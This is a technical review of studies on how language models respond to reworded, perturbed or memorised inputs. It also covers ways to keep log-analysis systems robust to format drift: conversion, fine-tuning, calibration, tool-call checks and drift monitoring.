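Programming exercises give stronger evidence of recall. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* used 50 problems from LeetCode, a popular practice site, and six models or settings from 2025: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The researchers edited each problem in up to ten steps and ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problem, so a pass means that the model had solved the original problem.

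Only GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning were given the deletion test, and they still passed in about 85% of cases after much of the text was removed. According to the abstract, 90% of the prompt was removed, but the described procedure deletes 10% of the *remaining* tokens at each step, which leaves 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, after ten steps. The models also still had the name of the function they were to write, which can be enough to describe the task. When the researchers replaced that name with the neutral `solved`, the median pass rate fell to 65%. Some of the passes may be sensible guesses from the remaining words, and others may be recalled solutions. The test can't distinguish between these, and the models couldn't ask for the missing details.

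In the other main test, the edits replaced single words that decide the task, such as "max" with "min". With the function name in place, 54% of the programs failed the original tests, which the study counts as a reaction to the change. The other 46% still solved the old problem. Without the name, the share that failed rose to 66%, so a familiar name seems to have led some models to write the familiar solution. The 54% covers up to ten successive changes, and between 8% and 15% of the problems were unsolved before any edit. A program that fails the old tests hasn't necessarily solved the new problem, and some that pass may have solved it, because the old tests don't always distinguish the two versions.

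The reasoning settings didn't help. After these one-word changes, they passed the original tests 1.6 points more often than the other settings, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Synonyms and new sentence structures

The other half of the evidence comes from edits that keep the meaning. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite test questions in two ways and ran 23 models on the rewritten questions, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025). Lexical rewrites replaced words with synonyms, while syntactic rewrites kept the words but changed the structure, for instance from active to passive.

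| Test | Measure | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | Accuracy, in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | F1, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, clinical cases | Score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract knowledge of language. The large drop on MMLU is doubtful evidence for this, because some rewrites changed more than style. In their example, the answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and replacing a name with a synonym removes information. On SQuAD, where the rewriting program had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged,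 the two kinds of edit reduced performance by similar amounts.

In the same study, larger models also lost more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss) but less on the other two tests. Part of the MMLU correlation is probably a floor effect, because the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 13% before any edit and its score could not drop much further.

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared fluent edits with corrupted text on six tasks. GPT-4o wrote most of the edits, and people checked whether each one was valid and whether it changed the correct answer. The score is the flip rate, with the answer key updated where necessary. For finding names in text, it is the average change in F1.

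The next table shows averages, in percent, of the published results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B (all 2024) and GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 (both 2025). Singlish is a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

| Task | Spelling | Capitals | Casual style | Singlish | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 6.4 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Linking pronouns to people | 4.5 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 24.3 |
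| Finding contradictions in a dialogue | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 10.6 | 28.2 |
| Judging sentiment | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| School mathematics | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Average | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 19.0 |

Fluent changes of style and dialect caused more flips than misspellings, as Otmakhova and colleagues conclude. Their overall averages, 2.9 for spelling and 11.3 for casual style, exaggerate the gap because the spelling average leaves out three tasks and the style average leaves out two different ones. A spelling edit also changes only a letter or two, while a change of style can rewrite the whole sentence. In the character tests described earlier, which put typos in a large share of words, corrupted letters did far more harm than any edit in this table. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran at a setting that makes their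 answers more random, which may have added flips.

Negation should be treated separately because it often changes the right answer. In one mathematics problem, a class has 12 girls and 12 boys, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team, so the number of students not on the team is 17. In the edited version, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, so the answer becomes 7. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret failures on such problems as a sign of memorisation, since the models seem to solve the familiar version. GPT-5 had the lowest flip rate, 7%, and Llama 3.1 the highest, 18%. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit the text contained did not consistently improve its results.

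### When a sentence pattern stands in for the meaning

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tests one surface cue, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. In the paper's example, a model should answer "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?" The question "Where is Paris undefined?" has the same grammatical pattern but makes no sense, so a model that still answers "France" may be responding to the pattern.

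To link sentence patterns to subjects on purpose, researchers trained the OLMo 2 models (2024) on facts from Wikipedia, with a different sentence pattern for each type of fact, such as countries or film genres. They then varied the wording and also swapped the patterns between subjects. The table gives the share of correct completions for the 13-billion-parameter version.

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
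|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, although antonyms should have disrupted its answers. The drop in the last column shows that the model relied on the pattern and not just on memory, because a model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would have given the answer with any pattern.

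The experiment shows that a model can learn this shortcut, though the training data strongly encouraged it. The sentences described two things as associated without naming the relation, so the pattern was one of the few clues to whether the model should supply a country or something else.

The evidence from models with ordinary training is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick on existing tasks. When judging the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with synonyms in familiar patterns and 0.36 with synonyms in unfamiliar ones. But the researchers didn't know which patterns the model had seen, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A model that gets a prompt wrong is likely to get it wrong again with a synonym in it, so sorting this way lowers the score for unfamiliar patterns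 whatever caused the original errors. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative.

A similar shortcut is possible in logs. If nearly all messages of the form "*word* password for *name* from *address*" in a model's training data begin with `Failed`, the model could treat any such message as a failure, whatever its first word is. The `Accepted` edit tests whether the model uses this shortcut.

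### Measurements inside the model

Tests of outputs can't show how a model reached an answer, and two versions of a record may get the same answer for different reasons. Internal measurements could in principle reveal this. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied 14 open-weight models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on 12 multiple-choice tests. If *H* is the table of numbers that represents *T* tokens at one layer, with *D* numbers (features) per token, and *H̃* is the same table after subtracting each feature's average over the tokens, the token covariance map is

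*C* = *H̃H̃*ᵀ / *D*.

Each entry of *C* shows how strongly the representations of two tokens vary together. Eliasof summarises the map by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of the variation along direction *i*. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it is spread evenly over ten. In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and rose again later, when the map showed more interaction between the question and the answer options.

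The compressed middle region covered nearly the same layers after Eliasof reworded the prompt. With longer instructions, those layers overlapped by 95% on average with the layers for the original prompt. But the overlap was 97% when Eliasof replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. Because the region also stays nearly the same when the content changes, its stability can't show that the model follows content, and a stable answer can't show this either.

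In the later layers, edits that changed the meaning altered the relations between answer options more than superficial controls did. But rewrites that kept the meaning also altered these relations strongly, sometimes more than the meaning-changing edits did. A large internal change therefore doesn't prove that a model has detected a change in meaning.

Pairs matched for length worked better. Eliasof made two versions of "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", one with "right of" and the other with the names Clara and David, keeping the number of tokens the same. Reversing the relation changed the later layers more than renaming the people did, in both Pythia 2.8B (2023) and Qwen2.5 7B (2024). The comparison used only 30 pairs for one model and 20 for the other. Part of the difference also comes from relabelling, because the measure depends on which option is correct and reversing the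 relation changes that.

Changing a model's internal state gives more direct evidence of what the model uses. Eliasof replaced one answer option in a prompt, then copied the model's representation of the replacement into its processing of the original prompt. The model switched its answer to the replacement in about 10% of cases. The copied representation therefore had some influence on the choice, but a tester would still need paired edits to tell whether this came from the option's meaning or its wording.

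### Content, patterns or both

Some results suggest that models follow content. Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested kept nearly all their accuracy when tools returned the same data in another format. Models also handle many unusual token splits, which would be hard if they depended on exact tokens. In *FLUKE*, the larger models answered most rewritten questions, including those in a dialect, as correctly as the originals.

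The strongest evidence that models match patterns comes from label-changing edits, where models kept giving the solutions to familiar programming problems after the task had changed. The older experiments with shuffled sentences also support this view, since classifiers often kept their answers when the new word order had changed the meaning. Label-preserving edits give weaker support because some of the largest drops in performance came from rewrites that had removed information.

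The two views are hard to separate. A model that connects `Failed` with an unsuccessful login has learned a pattern that matches the word's meaning. The difference appears only when the usual form and the facts point to different answers, as when the account is called `accepted`. Form can also carry content. Capital letters help identify names, which is probably why changing them mattered most when models had to find names.

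A third position, that the answer depends on the task and the edit, fits the evidence best. Negation caused a flip rate of 28% in dialogues and 13% in mathematics for the same five models. Larger models were less stable than small ones on one of Kostić and colleagues' tests but more stable on the other two. This position predicts little by itself, so an engineer would still need to measure the model on the actual task, with edits that resemble the expected change.

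None of these studies used log records, where recall may play a different role. Public collections such as HDFS and BGL have been online with their labels for years, so a model could label them correctly from memory. Label-changing edits are the simplest way to test for this. A model can't have memorised a company's private logs unless they were in its training data. It is more likely to rely on a pattern specific to that company's system, such as one machine producing most of the failures, so the paired edits should include successful logins on that machine.

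## Making a system withstand format changes

The first remedy is to convert records back to the old format before they reach the model. A model that relies partly on surface form can then still answer correctly after a software update, because it never receives the new format. Training, prompting and monitoring deal with the changes that conversion misses.

### Converting records to one standard form

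If a format change is known in advance, a fixed rule can reverse it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logs and other monitoring data, has a file format for such rules. According to its *Telemetry Schemas*, the files list the steps that convert data from one version of a layout to another, where conversion is possible. Engineers can't rely on this system yet, because OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Stability* forbids stable logging code that uses these files from changing its output until a moratorium ends.

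Unannounced changes need a converter that can find fields by itself. Mustafa (2026), in *O-Funnel*, presents a Python library released for this purpose in September 2026. It doesn't use a language model, and it works in four steps:

1. It turns an XML, JSON, CSV, HTML or key-value document into a tree of named values, then checks the tree against the source to make sure that nothing is missing.
2. The engineer describes each required field by its known names, the pattern of its values, a few examples or the fields usually found next to it.
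3. The program looks for places in the tree that fit the description and combines the evidence for each.
4. If no place fits, it reports the field as missing and gives a reason, such as two equally good candidates.

Let *sₖ*(*n*) be the confidence that evidence of type *k* gives to place *n*, and let *m* be the number of types that point there. Unless the name or position matches exactly, the combined score is

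*S*(*n*) = min(0.95, max *sₖ*(*n*) + 0.04(*m* − 1)).

If an update renames `user_name` to `userName`, the similar spelling gives a confidence of up to 0.85 and the neighbouring fields give 0.65, so the score is 0.89. If the value doesn't fit the expected pattern, the program lowers the confidence and flags the value, but still returns it.

Mustafa tested O-Funnel on 34,989 records from PubMed, a database of medical papers, before and after renaming five elements. For example, `PMID`, the record number, became `PubMedIdentifier`. The test compared O-Funnel with regular expressions, which search the raw text for fixed patterns. Both methods had an F1 score of 1.00 on the original records. After the renaming, the regular expressions scored 0.20 and O-Funnel still scored 1.00.

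That perfect score depends on a list of synonyms for two of the fields. Without the list, O-Funnel scored 0.89 and never found the record number. For the journal number, it used a neighbouring element, `ISSNLinking`, which often but not always contains the same number. This can cause the silent failures that O-Funnel is meant to prevent. Even with the list, it made a similar mistake in 38 records. The article's `Language` element had been renamed `Lang`, so the program used another element's `Language` attribute instead.

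The PubMed test simulated drift only by changing field names. In a separate test on small artificial documents, Mustafa also changed date styles and file formats, which O-Funnel handled well. But when the field names were replaced with meaningless codes such as `c1`, O-Funnel found none of the fields, while the regular expressions scored 0.86 because they could match the values. O-Funnel's score rose to 0.67 after it learned new names from values that had not been matched to any field.

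O-Funnel rejects malformed XML and JSON. It processed only 144 PubMed records per second on one processor core, which may be too slow for a busy log feed. Mustafa didn't test it on syslog messages or measure whether a language model answers better after the conversion.

A language model can also do the conversion. Bilal and colleagues suggest using one to map differently worded logs to a stable set of fields, as long as the system restricts the output format and keeps a link to the original lines. The link matters because the model may misread a new format.

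### Training on perturbed data

Engineers who control a model can fine-tune it (train it further) on perturbed examples. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues tried this with small code-writing models in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (February 2026). They used six base models from 2022 and 2023, counting CodeLlama 7B at two numerical precisions as two models.

They made nine types of edit to the English descriptions of programming tasks, three each at the level of characters, words and sentences. They then trained 14 variants of each base model: one on clean data, nine on one edit type each, three on all the edits at one level and one on a mixture of everything. The table shows the average share of 161 test problems that the models solved.

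| Training | Clean descriptions | Edited descriptions | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 6.2% | 19.9 |
| Clean data | 30.9% | 26.3% | 4.6 |
| Mixture of edits | 29.9% | 26.8% | 3.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on perturbed data improves robustness and slightly lowers scores on clean inputs. But training on clean data accounts for 20.1 of the 20.6 points gained on edited descriptions. Adding edits to the training data reduced the drop from clean to edited scores by a further 1.5 points, and about two thirds of that reduction came from a lower clean score. The effect also varied between models. On edited descriptions, adding edits to the training data raised the score of CodeLlama 7B at full precision by 3.9 points and lowered DeepSeek-Coder's by 2.8.

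The next table shows how well training on one type of edit transferred to others, for StarCoderBase 1B.

| Test descriptions | Trained on clean data | On character edits | On word edits | On sentence edits | On the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Character edits | 14.3% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word edits | 18.4% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |
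| Sentence edits | 18.9% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

Training on character edits slightly improved scores on character edits, but led to lower scores on word edits than training on clean text. Training on word edits led to lower scores than training on clean text, even on word edits. Training on a mixture of edits gave the most even results, but the mixture included every type of edit in the test, so these scores don't show how the model would handle a new type. A one-point difference represents fewer than two problems, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

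Training on one kind of character edit sometimes helped the model handle another. When the test changed capital letters, the model scored 14.8% after clean training and 16.3% after training on changed capitals. It did about as well after training only on typos (16.0%) or only on swapped letters (16.3%).

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of perturbed examples in training and found that a share of 50% to 70% best balanced scores on clean and perturbed inputs.

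In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) ran a harder test, checking whether the benefit carries over to new tasks. They trained four Llama and Qwen3 models from 2024 and 2025 on 48 datasets with several prompt wordings each, then tested them on 11 datasets with different tasks. In the most reliable method, each training step used examples with only one wording. This method raised Llama 3.2 1B's ROUGE-L score with the worst prompt from 0.21 to 0.36.

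They trace the advantage to conflicting updates. They found that different wordings would change 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions. Mixing the wordings in one training step partly cancels these changes out.

Two more complicated methods, which explicitly reward a model for treating different wordings alike, mostly did no better. They made the model more consistent across wordings on the training tasks, but this effect largely disappeared on new tasks. With every method, a large performance gap remained between the best and worst prompts, up to 40% to 57%.

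For a data feed, these results favour training on many realistic formats over training on one kind of noise. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reports that training on more prompt formats generally improved accuracy and agreement on formats not used in training. But more variety doesn't always help, as the earlier experiment with random delimiters showed.

### Changing the prompt or the inference method

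In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared five methods with ordinary prompting with two solved examples. They tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models from 2024, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The main measure was the spread in accuracy across ten formats, which differed in capitals, separators, spacing and the numbering of options.

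| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts the model's average preference for each answer | Smaller spread on 6 of 8 models; higher accuracy |
| Template ensemble | Averages the answer probabilities over five formats | Smaller spread on 4 of 8 models; lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers whose probability varies when random tokens replace 15% of the input | Lowest average rank for correct classification |
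| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added parameters | Much higher accuracy; smaller spread on only 1 of 8 models |
| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different outputs for different formats | Larger spread and lower accuracy than without the penalty |

Batch calibration is cheap because it needs no training and no extra runs. For a batch of *B* records, it chooses the answer *y* with the highest value of

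log *p*(*y* | *x*) − (1/*B*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *xᵢ*), summed over the batch.

If a new format makes the model favour "attack" for every record, the subtraction removes that bias, but it also removes a correct preference. Suppose the model gives nearly every login in a batch a 5% probability of being an attack, and one login a probability of 10%. For that login, "attack" scores about −2.3 + 3.0 = 0.7 and "normal" scores about −0.05, so the method labels it an attack even though the model gives it a 90% probability of being normal.

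Seleznyov and colleagues found that batch calibration ranked ahead of ordinary prompting on balanced data, but behind it when they made one answer correct for 90% of the examples. Anomalies often make up much less than 10% of log entries, so the method is risky for detecting them unless engineers adjust it for the expected rate.

Fine-tuning on examples from another dataset gave lower accuracy than ordinary prompting. New combinations of familiar capitals, separators and spaces had little effect, though fine-tuning had done little to reduce the spread in accuracy across formats to begin with.

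The larger GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 (both 2025) were more stable, with average spreads of 3.2 and 4.5 points on ten of the tasks, though the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some. Running each question in several formats and taking the most common answer lowered the average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points without reducing accuracy. This is less useful for incoming records, because a program that can rewrite a new record in five known formats can also convert it to the one the model already handles well.

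The study also found that models were more stable when a program compared the probabilities of the possible answers than when the models wrote an answer. Hua and colleagues found almost the opposite in the work described above. One likely reason is that Seleznyov and colleagues required written answers to match the expected text exactly, while Hua and colleagues had another model judge them. In a later test on school mathematics, Seleznyov and colleagues found that which way of generating long answers was more stable depended on the model.

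Simpler changes to the prompt, such as naming the delimiter or telling the model to remove invisible characters, can also help, but the earlier tests of them covered only a few models and faults.

For agents, a program can check each tool call before running it. If the call has an invalid tool name or lacks a required field, the program sends the model the specific errors and asks for a correction. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tests this method after renaming parameters, adding outdated examples to tool descriptions and adding similar tools to the list.

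With Qwen3.5 9B (2026), this raised success on 200 requests from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, repeating the request gave 61.0%. Of the 45 corrected calls, 12 were for requests that the model had also failed before the tools changed, so not all of the gain is recovery from drift. The gain was only 3 points for Llama 4 Scout (2025), which often left out the tool's name.

On a second set of requests, renaming or reordering parameters alone lowered Qwen's accuracy by less than 1 point, while adding a similar tool lowered it by nearly 5. The checks can't catch a valid call with the wrong content, such as one that searches the firewall log for the wrong day. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared their edits with 11 real changes announced by the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six matched directly, three were similar and two were larger reorganisations that the test didn't cover.

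### Detecting drift in operation

Wani and colleagues built a monitor that compares how often each log template occurs with how often it occurred in a baseline period. It divides the log into 10-second windows and counts the lines that match each known template. It also counts the lines that match no known template, separating those that contain an error keyword from those that don't.

The monitor then calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the recent counts fit an updated set of frequencies than the baseline set. A value near 1 means little has changed, and a value above 20 triggers an alarm. The calculation can use the whole history, or only the last 100 windows (about 17 minutes) so that older records don't hide a recent change.

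The researchers simulated drift by drawing 500 windows from a service's 2020 logs, then 500 in which 30% of the content came from its 2022 logs. They repeated this 50 times for each of five services. The table shows how often the first alarm came before the change and, when it came after, the average delay.

| Service | False alarms, last 100 windows | Delay | False alarms, whole history | Delay |
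|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0% | 13 min | 0% | 31 min |
| MMR | 20% | 4 min | 0% | 7 min |
| NLU | 86% | 6 min | 30% | 11 min |
| STR | 84% | 9 min | 22% | 22 min |
| STRS | 8% | 13 min | 0% | 33 min |

Every run produced an alarm, but for two services most of the alarms based on recent windows were false. The monitor ignored the first 100 windows, so these false alarms came from little more than an hour of normal logs. Using the whole history reduced the false alarms but roughly doubled the delay. Wani and colleagues suggest raising the threshold or having a person review the alarms.

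The simulated change was also easy to detect. Hardly any of the 2022 lines matched a 2020 template, so counting unknown lines would probably have revealed it too. A smaller update could be much harder to notice.

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. In a test on a demonstration application, the Bayes factor rose sharply when the researchers made services slow down and fail, although no one had changed the log format. The monitor can also miss a format change in the headers because it compares only templates. Counting records that fail to parse or lack a required field can reveal such changes.

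Measurements of the system itself can help identify an update. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a monitor for a parking service that raises an alarm only when three drift detectors agree. It raised one about 10 minutes after a real software update that changed the service's processor use. But the monitor didn't examine the log text, and one update isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

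A model may still work well after a drift alarm correctly detects a change in its input. *FAME* (2026) reports that 79.8% of the anomalous lines in a test on the BGL supercomputer logs came from templates not seen during setup, yet the detector found 97.7% of them. That figure doesn't cover false alarms on normal lines with new wording. After an alarm, engineers should check the model's answers on a sample of both normal and anomalous records before retraining it.

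### Using the suite in operation

The same perturbation suite can test each of these remedies, whether a converter, a newly trained model or a new prompt. Testers should apply the edits where real records enter the system, before any conversion, because a test that edits the converter's output misses errors in the converter. Recording the converted text as well helps testers trace a wrong answer to the converter or the model.

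Before a known upgrade, engineers can run the new software on a test machine and pass its logs through the whole system. If the new version isn't available yet, they can edit existing logs to match the changes described in the release notes, then check both the parser and the model's answers. This would have worked for the renamed OpenSSH program.

Testers also need to rerun the suite when the model or tokenizer changes, starting with the clean records. If the tokenizer has changed, they have to recalculate any severity measured in tokens.

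Each real format change should become a new test case containing some records in both the old and new formats, with their correct answers. The system is best scored on this case before anyone writes a conversion rule or adds the new format to the training data, because the score then shows how well the system handles a change it wasn't prepared for. After the fix, the case can only show whether the fix still works.

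If the tester holds back some types of edit from prompt tuning, those types should stay out of the training data too, so that the test still measures how well the model handles unfamiliar formats. The latest real format changes are a good source of new edits when the held-back ones need replacing.
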